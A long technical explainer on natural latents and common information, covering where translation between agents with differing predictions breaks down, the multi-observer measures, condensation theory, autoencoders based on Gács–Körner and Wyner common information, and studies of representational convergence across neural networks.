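A stronger version of the theorem, which one reader wanted, is false. It would guarantee a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only a bounded increase in redundancy error. The noisy bit is a counterexample. Let Q be X with probability 0.1 and a blank otherwise. Q has a mediation error of 0.9 × 0.955 = 0.859 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0045 bits. A constant has a larger mediation error than Q, at 0.955 bits, and every other function of the data has a redundancy error of at least 0.045 bits, ten times that of Q. Making Q blank more often raises this ratio without limit. The stronger version fails because a deterministic latent must either include a fact or leave it out, and cannot reveal it only occasionally as a stochastic latent can.

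### When predictions differ

The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X and Y. Real agents rarely do, and an AI system won't if it predicts better than people do. Ideally, a small difference in predictions would cause only a small loss in translation.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that translation between two agents' concepts can fail. Suppose a random string X of a million bits goes into a communication channel and a string Y comes out. Y equals X if the channel works and is an independent random string if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

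X is an excellent natural latent for Alice because it is a perfect mediator and, on average, Y leaves only about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about it. A constant is an excellent natural latent for Bob because it is a perfect redund and leaves only about a billionth of a bit of dependence unexplained. But nobody can compute Alice's latent from Bob's, because hers contains a million bits and his contains none.

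Wentworth measures the difference between the agents' predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖P′) = Σ p log₂(p/p′),

which is the average evidence, in bits, that one observation drawn from P gives in favour of P over P′. Between Alice and Bob, it is about 50 bits in either direction. Making the strings longer increases the gap between the latents without increasing the divergence, so no bound based on divergence alone can rescue the guarantee.

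Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is enough that someone who began with no preference between the two models would be almost certain which was right after a single observation. Wentworth himself suggests that the mistake may be treating the two distributions as close. He is reluctant to give up this measure of closeness, though, because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics, where the measure fits naturally.

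Changing the measure would not be enough. Suppose Bob is certain the channel is broken, while Alice thinks it works one time in a thousand. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Alice's best latent is "the string if X and Y match, and otherwise a blank", which has a total error of about 0.023 bits. Under her probabilities, it contains about 1,000 bits that Bob's constant latent does not. The continuity bound for the region of tension allows a gap this large because it includes the logarithm of the alphabet size, and that logarithm is a million here.

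### Ways around the problem

One of Wentworth's proposals is to choose latents more carefully. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a latent made by drawing a fresh copy of each observable from its distribution given the others. It argues that this latent's errors are within a fixed bound of the best possible, so if it performs badly, no very good latent exists. In the channel example, the fresh copies almost always repeat the string in Alice's model and are almost always noise in Bob's. The agents still disagree about how often each kind of value occurs, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what a given value implies about X and Y. In July 2024, Wentworth added a bound of this kind for any two distributions, which he called mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

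A better choice for both Alice and Bob in this example is the latent "the string if X and Y match, and otherwise a blank", which is an excellent natural latent in both of their models. It is almost always X in Alice's model and almost always a blank in Bob's, so it barely differs from the latent each of them started with. A theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* covers this situation. If a latent stays natural when the weights in a mixture change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. Requiring latents to stay natural under such changes would rule out both of the original choices.

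Another proposal is to assume that the environment has one true distribution and require both agents' latents to be natural under it. But the agents can't observe that distribution directly, so they couldn't be sure that their latents met the requirement.

Readers also questioned whether the behaviour is a problem. One gave the example of a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain. The paper contains little information compared with a brain, yet it should completely change the concepts researchers use. Another suggested that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of latents for each instead of looking for one latent for the mixture. Two systems with somewhat different training data may also never disagree the way Alice and Bob do.

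The algorithmic version of natural latents, named after Ray Solomonoff, doesn't use probabilities. It measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, as Romashchenko and Muchnik do. The proof of the main theorem carries over almost unchanged, so if m explains what two strings x and y have in common, and short programs can compute r from either string, then a short program can compute r from m. If the agents start with different background knowledge, the bounds grow by the length of the program needed to describe the difference.

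In the channel example, Alice and Bob would now look at the same two strings. If the strings match, Bob's empty latent does not explain why, so he has to abandon it. If they don't match, nobody can compute x from y, so Alice has to abandon her latent. One reader objected that this doesn't really relax the requirement of agreement, because the agents must now have the same data. They can still have different expectations, but there is no guarantee about observations only one of them has made.

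### The wider programme

Natural latents are part of a larger research programme. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that matters far away. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same ones.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has criticised the technical side of this programme. He talked with Wentworth about a problem with one of Wentworth's claims and wrote up the exchange as a dialogue. By Soares's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind after Soares had tried several times to get the point across. Wentworth said that the dialogue did not importantly misrepresent his views. Soares had the impression that Wentworth's other technical claims about natural abstractions had similar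 problems, but he had no equally short refutation of them.

Soares did not spell out the wider criticism, so we can only check the claims one at a time. The translation theorem is sound, and its proof takes three lines. The first proof that deterministic latents suffice contained a serious error, which two outsiders found within weeks of starting to work through it. A computer-checked proof has since replaced the original. The guarantee for agents with slightly different predictions is still incomplete.

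The hypothesis is a claim about the world, and none of these theorems proves it. They apply only to concepts that are close to being natural latents, and many things people care about may not be. For example, a colleague's loyalty may affect much of what they do, even though no single part of their behavior is enough to determine whether they are loyal. Such a concept might explain the dependence between observations, but it would not be a redund, so an AI system could explain the same observations without having that concept.

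The theory is also not yet ready for practical use. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its authors warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions. The authors plan to work out a general theory of agents first.

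## What changes when there are more than two observers?

Both classical definitions extend to K views, X₁ to X_K. Gács–Körner common information becomes the entropy of the largest variable that every observer can compute with certainty. Wyner common information becomes the least information that a variable can carry about the views while making them all conditionally independent.

Adding an observer cannot raise the Gács–Körner value, because the new observer must also be able to compute the same symbols from its own view. *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (2024) notes that the value cannot exceed the mutual information of any pair of views. It is therefore zero whenever two observers have independent views, even if there are a thousand observers in total.

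Adding an observer never lowers the Wyner value. If Q makes K + 1 views independent, it also makes the first K of them independent, and it carries no more information about those K than about all K + 1. The best Q for the larger group therefore also works for the smaller group, so the smaller group's Wyner value is no higher. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) proves this and notes that the other measures of common information behave differently.

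Suppose two or more observers read the same hidden fair bit, and each independently misreads it one time in ten. The Gács–Körner value is zero for any number of observers. The argument used for the flipped bit shows that, among all variables that make the readings conditionally independent, the hidden bit still has the least mutual information with them. The Wyner value is 0.742 bits for two observers, 0.862 for three and 0.997 for ten.

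Himanshu Tyagi, Prakash Narayan and Piyush Gupta extended the Gács–Körner measure to many views. Their largest common function can be built one view at a time:

1. Find the component label of X₁ and X₂, using their support graph.
2. Treat that label as a single view, and find its component label with X₃.
3. Continue until every view has had its turn.

This works because anything the first three observers can all compute is a function of the first label and also a function of X₃. The second label is the largest variable with both properties. The order of the views does not affect the result.

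Canonical correlation analysis also becomes ambiguous with more than two sets of variables. Karakasis and Saad recount that the statistician Jon Kettenring catalogued five criteria for extending it. These criteria agree for two sets but differ for three or more.

### Three observers and three bits

Let p, q and r be independent fair bits. Three observers see

X₁ = (p,q), X₂ = (q,r) and X₃ = (p,r).

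There is no noise, and each pair of observers has exactly one bit in common, with all three classical measures equal to 1 bit. But all three observers together have nothing in common. The recursive construction gives q for the first two observers, and q is independent of what the third sees, so the next label is constant.

Going from two observers to three lowers the Gács–Körner value from 1 bit to 0 but raises the Wyner value from 1 bit to 3. If the first two views are independent given Q, then Q must determine q, because both views contain it. The same argument applied to the other two pairs shows that Q must also determine p and r, so it carries all 3 bits.

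No compromise between these two answers works well. For several views, the mediation error is the total correlation given Q,

H(X₁|Q) + H(X₂|Q) + H(X₃|Q) − H(X₁,X₂,X₃|Q),

which is at least I(X₁;X₂|Q). If this is small, Q nearly determines q, which the third observer knows nothing about. That observer's redundancy error and the mediation error therefore add up to at least 1 bit, and the same holds for the other two observers. The three views therefore have no natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, exact or approximate.

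In the noisy bit, a single shared variable fails only because the copies are imperfect. In this example it fails even with perfect copies, because different groups of observers share different things.

### Filing information by who needs it

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, replaces the single shared variable with several latents, each assigned to the observers whose views it helps to describe. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks can store as much text as they like, but they want to fetch as little as possible.

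The starting point is a random-variable model, a finite family of variables X₁, …, X_K with a joint distribution. Eisenstat calls these "given" variables rather than observations because dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it.

A latent-variable model adds a latent Q_A for each nonempty set A of observers, though most of these may be constant. The set A is the latent's scope, or its tags in Demski's picture. The only requirement is that the latents whose scopes include observer i together determine Xᵢ. The latents may involve randomness that the given variables do not contain.

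To score the model on a set B of observers, add up the entropies of all latents whose scopes overlap B:

simple score of B = Σ H(Q_A), over all A that overlap B.

This sum overcharges when one latent helps to describe another. A notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if the clerk is certain to fetch the notebook on differential equations too. The conditioned score allows for this by replacing each entropy with

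H(Q_A | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A).

Neither score can be less than H(X_B), the joint entropy of the views in B, because the fetched latents determine those views. A condensation is perfect if the conditioned score equals H(X_B) for every B.

For the three observers, the two scores coincide in each of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Bits to describe one view | Bits to describe two views | Bits to describe all three |
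|---|---|---|---|
| Each view in its own private latent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p, q and r together in one latent for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One bit in a latent for each pair | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum (joint entropy) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first arrangement is what remains if every observer must be able to compute the shared variable, as Gács and Körner require. The second uses Wyner's explanation. The third assigns p to observers 1 and 3, q to observers 1 and 2, and r to observers 2 and 3. This third arrangement meets the minimum everywhere, so it is a perfect condensation.

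A latent's scope matters as much as its content. In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic. A perfect condensation puts the topic in a latent for all three words. If that latent covers only the second and third words, the first word's own latent must also contain the topic. Describing the first two words then takes 4 bits instead of 3, because the topic is included twice.

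### When the minimum is attainable

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Every view in a latent's scope determines that latent on its own.
- The latents form a hierarchy. Once we know all the latents with strictly larger scopes than Q_A, the only latents that can tell us more about Q_A are those with smaller scopes inside A.

Many distributions have no perfect condensation. One example is two independent fair bits and a third view that records whether they differ. Any two of these views are independent, so by the first condition they cannot share a latent. Each view therefore needs its own private bit, so describing all three takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2.

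Demski traces such failures to interaction information, which for three views is I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|X₃). In a perfect condensation of three views, it equals the entropy of the latent shared by all three, so it cannot be negative. Interaction information is 1 bit for the topic and its words, 0 bits for the observers of p, q and r, and −1 bit for the two bits and their comparison.

In that last case, the scores cannot all be arbitrarily close to their minimums either. If every score is within ε bits of its minimum, each pair's shared latents have at most 2ε bits of entropy, so the private latents need at least 3 − 12ε bits in total. But the score for all three views is at most 2 + ε, so ε must be at least 1/13 of a bit, whatever the arrangement.

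*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) works through a case that comes close to the minimum. The data are 36 points in a plane, in four clusters of the same shape that are arranged in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones has a perfect score for the whole set, but describing the last point alone requires all the points before it. A neural network that turns one block of random numbers into all the points has the same weakness. A model with separate latents for the common shape, the position of each group, the centre of each cluster and the scatter of each point does much better on small sets. Its scores still exceed the minimum because a few points don't exactly determine the latents above them.

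### Two agents who condense the same data

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same views. For a scope A, Gillen and Chiang use the term "upward cone" for the group containing Q_A and every latent whose scope contains A. By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, Alice's cone for A and Bob's cone for A are functions of each other.

For the scope {1,2}, the proof goes as follows:

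1. X₁ alone determines Alice's cone, and so does X₂.
2. Bob's latents for observer 1 determine X₁, and his latents for observer 2 determine X₂. Each of these two collections therefore determines Alice's cone.
3. Given the latents that belong to both collections, the collections are independent. A variable that both determine must then be a function of the latents they have in common, and these are Bob's cone for {1,2}.

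For a larger scope, the third step is repeated with one more observer at a time. Swapping the agents proves the other direction.

In the example with p, q and r, Bob must therefore also have a latent equivalent to q for observers 1 and 2, and corresponding latents for the other two pairs. Under the single-variable theory, there was nothing to agree on.

The theorem needs cones because individual latents may differ between observers. In Kirchner's example, Alice could store the word "cat" in the first word's own latent, while Bob stores only which of the topic's two words it is. Repeating the topic information adds no penalty to Alice's score, because the score is conditioned on the topic latent. Bob's latent for the word determines Alice's only when combined with the topic.

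Agreement also depends on how the agents divide the data into views. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes a condensed representation as one where a small part of the information answers a typical question. Two agents who divide the data differently have different typical questions, and the theorem does not relate their latents.

### Mediation and redundancy

With only two observers, the conditions for a good condensation are almost the same as those for a natural latent. Let Q be the shared latent, and let the private latents be X₁ and X₂ themselves, which is the best choice under the conditioned score. The excess over the minimum is then

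- H(Q|X₁) for the first observer
- H(Q|X₂) for the second
- I(X₁;X₂|Q) + H(Q|X₁,X₂) for both together.

The first two are the deterministic redundancy errors. The third is the mediation error plus any randomness that remains in Q once both views are known. A perfect condensation of two views therefore exists exactly when they have an exact natural latent.

Gillen and Chiang extend the comparison to more than two views. A natural latent always gives a condensation with up to twice the error. To construct it, they assign the natural latent to all observers and use each view as its own private latent. Their derivation also makes the agreement theorem for natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's, because no scope is larger than the set of all observers, and the cone contains just one latent.

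In the other direction, a condensation usually gives something weaker. The collection of all latents whose scopes include at least two observers explains the dependence between the views, but a single view may not determine it. Gillen and Chiang prove that the views nearly determine it even when any one of them is left out, and they call such a variable a weak natural latent. For the three observers, the collection is (p,q,r). Each observer lacks one of the bits, but any two observers together know all three.

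A group has an ordinary natural latent only if the latents assigned to everyone in it contain almost everything that its members share. The topic meets this condition for the three words. In the example with p, q and r, each pair has a natural latent, but the full group does not.

### What noise does

Suppose independent noise makes the two copies of p differ with probability 0.005, and likewise for q and r. No two observers can compute a common variable any more, so a perfect condensation could contain only private latents, which would have to be independent. But each pair of views still has 0.955 bits of mutual information, so no perfect condensation exists, just as with two observers.

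The scores barely change, however. For each pair, let the shared latent be one observer's copy of the bit, and give the other observer a private correction that records whether the copies differ. We can arrange this so that each observer holds one correction. The scores are then:

| Views to describe | Score (bits) | Minimum (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.045 | 2 |
| Two | 3.091 | 3.045 |
| All three | 3.136 | 3.136 |

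These figures are entropies. As Demski points out, recording a single flip of a biased coin takes a whole bit, so a real notebook could not store one correction in 0.045 bits.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits the excess of the conditioned score into two parts. One is the reconstruction error, the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains given the views in B. The other is the Markov error, which measures how far the latents depart from the hierarchy. Neither part can be negative, so a small excess means both are small.

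The proof for perfect condensations then carries over, using the inequality that bounded the uncertainty about a redund given a mediator. The uncertainty about Alice's cone given Bob's is at most

Σ H(Alice's cone | Xᵢ) + Bob's Markov errors,

where the sum runs over the observers in the scope. Suppose Alice uses the first observer's copy of q and Bob uses the second observer's copy. Bob's latents are independent, so his Markov error is zero, and the bound is 0 + 0.045 bits. That is exactly the uncertainty about one copy given the other.

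This version of the bound weakens as the scope grows. If both agents keep every excess below ε, a scope of m observers gives a bound of (2m − 1)ε. For example, if twenty observers each misread a hidden bit one time in ten, each view leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the bit. Twenty such terms add up to 9.4 bits, which is useless as a limit on a variable with only 1 bit of entropy.

Eisenstat's general theorem solves this problem by allowing groups of observers instead of single observers. Ten of the views together leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so if we split the twenty observers into two groups of ten, Bob's latents determine it to within about 0.006 bits, plus his Markov error. However, we must include all of Bob's latents whose scopes contain at least one member of each group, not just those that cover all twenty observers. According to Gillen and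 Chiang, the larger collection recovers information that has leaked from one concept into its neighbours.

### Almost perfect condensation

In the example with twenty observers, the hidden bit scores badly when the question concerns one view, although groups of ten views identify it almost perfectly. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore proposes conditions that ask for less than a low score:

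- Only a limited number of latents vary.
- Any set of views that includes more than k members of a latent's scope determines that latent to within ε bits.
- The latents fit the hierarchy to within ε bits.

Eisenstat's example uses biased dice drawn from a bag. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums can reveal each die's bias. As with the earlier dice, this works directly if the bag holds only a few kinds of dice, but a continuous bias must be rounded first.

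How closely two such condensations match depends on how much the scopes within each one differ. Eisenstat calls a condensation well separated if, for any two of its shared latents, one scope contains more than k observers that the other lacks. If both agents' condensations are well separated, their latents match one to one. If only Alice's is, Bob's latents fall into groups that match hers. If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents still determines each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat reports these results without a full statement or proof.

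Separation is hard to satisfy when working out a latent requires a large k. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and another the shape of a branch. Working out the tree's position may require points from all over the tree, and therefore a large k. But if k is larger than the region between the two latents' scopes, the theorem cannot separate them.

A random walk shows how observers can agree without separation. At each step, the walker moves up or down at random, and the views are the positions over time. Alice stores the position at some middle moment in a latent for the whole walk, then does the same for each half, and so on. Her hierarchy is exact because, given the stored position, the walk before that moment is independent of the walk after it. Bob cuts the walk at different moments, and his hierarchy is exact for the same reason. Their latents do not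 match one to one, but a few of his positions from nearby moments predict each of hers with little uncertainty.

Using any of this on real data requires searching for a good condensation. Kirchner notes that Eisenstat's paper explains what a good condensation is but gives no algorithm for finding one. The number of possible scopes roughly doubles with each added observer, reaching 1,048,575 for twenty observers. Demski also objects that the theory penalizes fetching information but not the computation needed to use it. The theory also assumes that questions arrive in batches, because otherwise there would be no penalty for storing the same shared information separately for each question.

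## Can shared information be measured between trained neural networks?

Suppose two trained, deterministic networks are given the same image, and let X and Y be their activations, the numbers that each network computes from it. If neither network loses any detail, each set of activations determines the image and therefore the other set. Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner common information then all equal the entropy of the image. Two untrained networks with random weights would give the same result if they also kept every detail, so we learn nothing from it about the trained networks' concepts.

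A finite sample can hide the loss of detail. As with the large alphabets earlier, if no two of 1,024 images produce the same activations in either network, the estimated common information is 10 bits, whatever the networks have learned.

If the networks instead receive different noisy views, the support graph is usually connected, so the exact common information is zero. Further processing can't restore it, because anything computable from a network's activations is also computable from its view.

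### Choosing the variables

The question is more substantive when the networks receive separate views, such as a photograph and its caption, because they can then share only the information that both views contain.

Compression also helps, even when the networks read the same input. If X and Y are the labels that two classifiers give to one image, their exact common information consists of the distinctions both classifiers make in the same way. But a single inconsistent label can merge two groups of labels.

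A third choice is how to read the activations. Suppose Y is an encrypted copy of X, made with a fixed key. Their mutual information is as large as possible, but no ordinary decoder could find it. Researchers therefore measure *usable information*, which is how much a decoder of a chosen type can reduce uncertainty. They train the decoder to predict a known factor, such as the colour of an object, and subtract its average prediction error in bits from the factor's entropy. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information and can be negative if the decoder has overfitted.

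In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, X and Y are parts of the world, and each network's latent is a candidate for Q. The errors of Q are therefore properties of a single network's latent, and the translation theorem relates that latent to those of other networks. Most empirical studies instead compare the activations of two networks directly, so their results don't automatically apply to natural latents.

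### An autoencoder based on Gács and Körner

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a sample drawn from that distribution. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed reference distribution. On average, this penalty is at least as large as the information the latents carry about the input.

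Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, use one encoder for X and another for Y. Each encoder produces a distribution for the shared latents Q and another for private latents of its own. The loss has four parts:

reconstruction error + λ·D + β_c·(charge for Q) + β_u·(charge for the private latents)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two encoders' distributions for Q, so the second part penalizes disagreement. The penalty for storing information is higher in the private latents than in Q, which favors using Q for anything that both views contain. During training, the sample of Q comes from either encoder with equal probability, so the decoders have to work with samples from both.

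For one test, Kleinman and colleagues made pairs of computer-generated scenes with the same object shape, object size and viewing angle, and chose the three colours independently for each scene. They then measured the usable information in the latents:

| Factor | Entropy (bits) | In the shared latents | In the private latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shared) | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape (shared) | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
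| Viewing angle (shared) | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Floor colour | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |

The shared latents contain about 8.5 of the 8.9 bits that the scenes share, and almost no information about the colours. In a similar test on flat shapes with independent positions, the shared latents contained nearly all the information about shape and size, but only 2.88 of the 5.32 bits about rotation. Some of the rotation is invisible, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

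In another experiment, the two views were handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random angle. The shared latents mostly described the digit, and the private ones its rotation and thickness. A contrastive network, which learns to match the two members of a pair, kept the digit's class but discarded the rotation. With pairs of frames from short animations, the penalty for Q generally fell as the time between frames grew. But this penalty is only a rough guide to common information. It was 15.0 for the scenes above, although they share only 8.9 bits, and Kleinman and colleagues note that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

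### Why the exact version still collapses

Kleinman and colleagues derive their loss from an exact problem: maximize I(X;Q), subject to p(q|x) = p(q|y) for every pair (x,y) that can occur. For finite alphabets, this maximum always equals Gács and Körner's measure, although they present it as a generalization that allows random functions. The constraint gives Q the same conditional distribution at both ends of each edge in the support graph, and therefore throughout each component, as in the earlier collapse proof. Q therefore depends on X only through the component label K, so I(X;Q) = I(K;Q) ≤ H(K), with equality when Q = K.

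If the support graph is connected, K is constant and the value is zero. The constraint is slightly weaker than the double Markov conditions. With two independent fair bits, for example, it allows Q to record whether the bits differ, but this Q gives no information about either bit alone, so it does not increase I(X;Q).

The autoencoder can keep noisy information only because its penalty for disagreement is finite. To see how this works, let both encoders report the noisy bit with the same error probability a, and choose a to maximize I(X;Q) − λD. The encoders disagree only when the views differ, so D averages 0.005·(1 − 2a)·log₂((1 − a)/a). The best choices are:

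| Weight λ | Best error probability a | Information Q keeps about X (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.165 | 0.35 |
| 50 or more | 0.5 | 0 |

In this simplified version, the weight λ determines whether the noisy bit counts as almost fully shared or not shared at all. Kleinman and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in most of their experiments. Their full loss has other parts, so their λ is not directly comparable to the one here, but 0.1 is a lenient setting.

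The collapse does not appear in their test scenes because the shared factors match exactly. The 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles give the support graph 480 components, with an entropy of 8.9 bits.

One of their examples does have noise. Both views contain a bit C plus a small noise term, and the two noise terms are correlated. They say the exact common information is 1 bit because a threshold recovers C from either view. That is true if the noise is bounded. But their formula for the mutual information assumes Gaussian noise, which occasionally crosses any threshold, so the exact common information is zero.

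The disagreement penalty also gives a limit on the redundancy error. Suppose Q is a sample from the encoder that reads X. Then I(Q;Y|X) is zero, and

average D = I(Q;X|Y) + how far Y's encoder is, on average, from the true p(q|y).

The last term can't be negative, so the average of D over new pairs estimates an upper limit on the remaining redundancy error. Kleinman and colleagues tabulate the information in the latents, but not this limit.

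### An autoencoder based on Wyner

Ryu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Wyner VAE*, start from the requirement that Q explain the dependence between the views. Their model draws Q and two private latents independently, then generates X from Q and one private latent, and Y from Q and the other. The views are therefore independent given Q in the model. A joint encoder, which reads both views, infers Q from the data. Training minimizes

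misfit between the model and the data + λ·I(X,Y;Q)

where the misfit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and training uses an upper bound on each part. The second part favours the explanation with the least information, as in Wyner's definition. A larger λ moves information from the shared latents to the private ones. In a second stage, Ryu and colleagues train encoders that infer Q from one view alone, so that they can generate a plausible Y for a given X.

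The misfit is at least I(X;Y|Q), the mediation error of the encoder's Q. In practice, training computes the misfit only up to a constant that depends on the unknown entropy of the data, so we can compare two models but can't tell how large the error is.

For a synthetic test, Ryu and colleagues generated pairs of ten-dimensional vectors related only through a label with five equally likely values. Raising λ from 0 to 0.05 lowered the average error score for predicting one vector from the other from 16.16 to 16.03, but the model fitted the pairs slightly less well, with a score of 32.64 instead of 32.54. At λ = 0.1, the penalty prevented the model from capturing the label.

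Another experiment paired images of handwritten digits so that the second digit was always one more than the first, with 9 followed by 0. Here λ = 0.1 gave the best balance. The private latents captured more of the handwriting style, but the model was slightly less accurate at generating the right digit. Other tests paired handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers, and lists of attributes with photographs of faces.

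### What each autoencoder would keep

On most of these datasets, the two approaches should find nearly the same Q. In the scenes, the shared factors can be computed from each view and explain all of the dependence, so the Gács–Körner and Wyner requirements lead to the same variable. The same is almost true of the paired digits, because a clear image determines its digit. Good results on such data therefore don't show which kind of sharing a method has learned.

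The two differ when the noise is correlated. If the noise in the example with the bit C is small and Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.99 between the views, the mutual information is about 3.8 bits, 1 from C and 2.8 from the noise. A complete explanation needs about 4.8 bits, because it must include C and whatever the noise terms share. If we penalize disagreement with a weight well above 50, Q drops the noise but can keep almost all of C, since the two views almost never lead to different values of C.

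Kleinman and colleagues ran a version of this test with their scenes by making the colours in the second view depend on those in the first. The shared latents still described the shape, size and angle, and the private latents still described the colours. A Wyner-based autoencoder that fit the data well would have to put some of the colour information in Q.

With the noisy bit, the solution to the strict Gács–Körner problem keeps no information, while the solution to Wyner's problem keeps the hidden bit, with 0.995 bits of information. Both autoencoders replace a strict requirement with a penalty, so what they keep depends on both λ and the data.

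### Agreement that the encoders create

Views that share nothing can still have a low penalty on the training data. Karakasis and Saad explain this by counting dimensions. With N training samples, each feature of a view is a list of N numbers. If the features of one view span d₁ dimensions and those of the other span d₂, the two spans must overlap in at least d₁ + d₂ − N dimensions. With 1,000 samples and 600 dimensions for each view, at least 200 pairs of features are perfectly correlated, even if the views are unrelated.

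Kernel methods, which expand each view into a very large set of functions, can make this much worse. With a Gaussian kernel and no penalty on complicated functions, every canonical correlation equals 1 for any dataset. A penalty prevents this, but the result then depends on the penalty and the kernel's width. Karakasis and Saad conclude that a correlation is informative only when compared with the value the same settings give for unrelated views.

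Neural encoders can achieve perfect agreement more directly by mapping nearly all training samples to zero and the rest to a few fixed values, identically for both views. The outputs have the required variances but need not reflect anything in the data. Requiring the latents to reconstruct the inputs rules out this solution, but the encoders can still give each training pair its own code for the decoders to look up. Testing on new pairs can expose both failures.

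### When we can identify a common factor

Karakasis and Saad describe two sets of conditions that guarantee recovery of a common factor g when each view is an unknown function of g and a private factor.

Lyu and colleagues assume two views, each of which determines both the shared factor g and its own private factor, with all the factors independent. If the encoders are invertible and their shared outputs are perfectly correlated, those outputs contain exactly the information in g. If each encoder's shared output is also independent of its private output, the private outputs recover the private factors.

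Karakasis and Sidiropoulos need weaker assumptions because they want to recover only g. Each view must determine g, and the views must be independent given g. Their method requires the codes from all the views to agree and makes the shared code reconstruct the views as well as possible. In practice, they reconstruct each view from the codes of the others, so storing a view's private details in its code doesn't improve the reconstruction. The code contains something about g if the average of at least one view changes with g, and all of g if the averages of all the views together determine it. The averages matter because the method measures squared error. If g affected only how widely the views vary, knowing g would not improve the reconstruction.

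Both theorems assume that g is what the earlier sections call an exact natural latent, so they don't cover the noisy bit or the two thermometers, where no variable meets both requirements. Karakasis and Saad know of no theory for the case where only the views together determine g.

The guarantees also assume we know the full distribution and the number of common dimensions. Neither method comes with a proof that encoders trained on a finite sample approach the right answer. The closest result is a bound by Lyu and colleagues on how much private information enters the shared code.

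### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge to a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the 10 nearest neighbours in each model's representation space and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

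Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of models. They compared neighbour overlap with global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities between items in one model with those in the other.

CKA scores are biased in favor of large models. Even when two representations are independent, their expected score grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so their best match is likely to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole search for the best match, and using a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero point.

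The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them or the global arrangement. They found the same pattern with video and text.

### Coarse or fine agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even neighbour overlap reflects only coarse agreement. Among 1,024 items, an item's 10 nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and many are only loosely related to that item. Adding items brings the neighbours closer and makes the test finer.

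| Collection searched | Overlap of 10 neighbours | Overlap of the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image–caption pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew. Between a vision model and a language model, it stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two models agree on broad categories but arrange the items inside each category differently. For example, a vision model may match a photo of a car with photos of other cars taken from the same angle, while a language model may match the photo's caption with captions about the same make.

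They also found that the link with language ability levelled off for recent models and was much weaker with a million items. The overlap fell when an image could have several valid captions.

This resembles the earlier contrast between labels and quantities, where observers with noisy views could share a category almost perfectly but not every detail within it. It is only an analogy, because neighbour overlap is not measured in bits of shared information.

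### Why the tests disagree

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and compares relations, while CKA is global and compares distances. The study used a global measure of relations, the minimum spanning tree, which connects all items using the shortest total length of links. The trees of different models also became more alike as the models improved.

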